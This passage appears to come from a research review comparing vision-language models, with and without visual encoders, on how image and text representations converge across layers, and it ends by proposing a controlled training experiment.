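The amount of training may also matter. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) followed models without an encoder as they learnt from documents. Their prediction loss fell from 2.35 to 1.52 between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, but replacing the page with a plain image never raised the loss by more than 0.11. The models had mostly learnt language rather than how to use the image. A layer profile from this stage would reveal little about a mature model of the same design. Zhu and Wu's comparison might also reflect differences in ability, since EVE scored 52.3 on MMBench, the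 lowest of their six models.

Even among adapter-based models, the language model affects how similarity changes across layers. Yu and Lee attribute Qwen2-VL's different division of layers to its language model, since their two LLaVA models resembled each other despite different training data and numbers of image tokens. But Qwen2-VL also encodes images differently, which could also explain the result. Krojer and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their mid-layer leap varied between language models that had the same encoders and training. Gemma 3 and InternVL 3 also differ sharply in their middle layers, although both are adapter-based.

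Some newer models combine design features in ways that could separate these causes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an existing text model extended with discrete image and audio codes, which it learns to predict. If its image and text representations became similar in the late layers, predicting image codes could not explain why the two stay apart in Chameleon. The same paper describes Gemma 4 12B as having no encoder and projecting raw image patches directly into the language model. Comparing it with Gemma 3 would not isolate the effect of the encoder, because other things also changed between generations. The cleanest test would be to train one language model on the same data with and without a pretrained encoder and measure image-text similarity at every layer of both versions.
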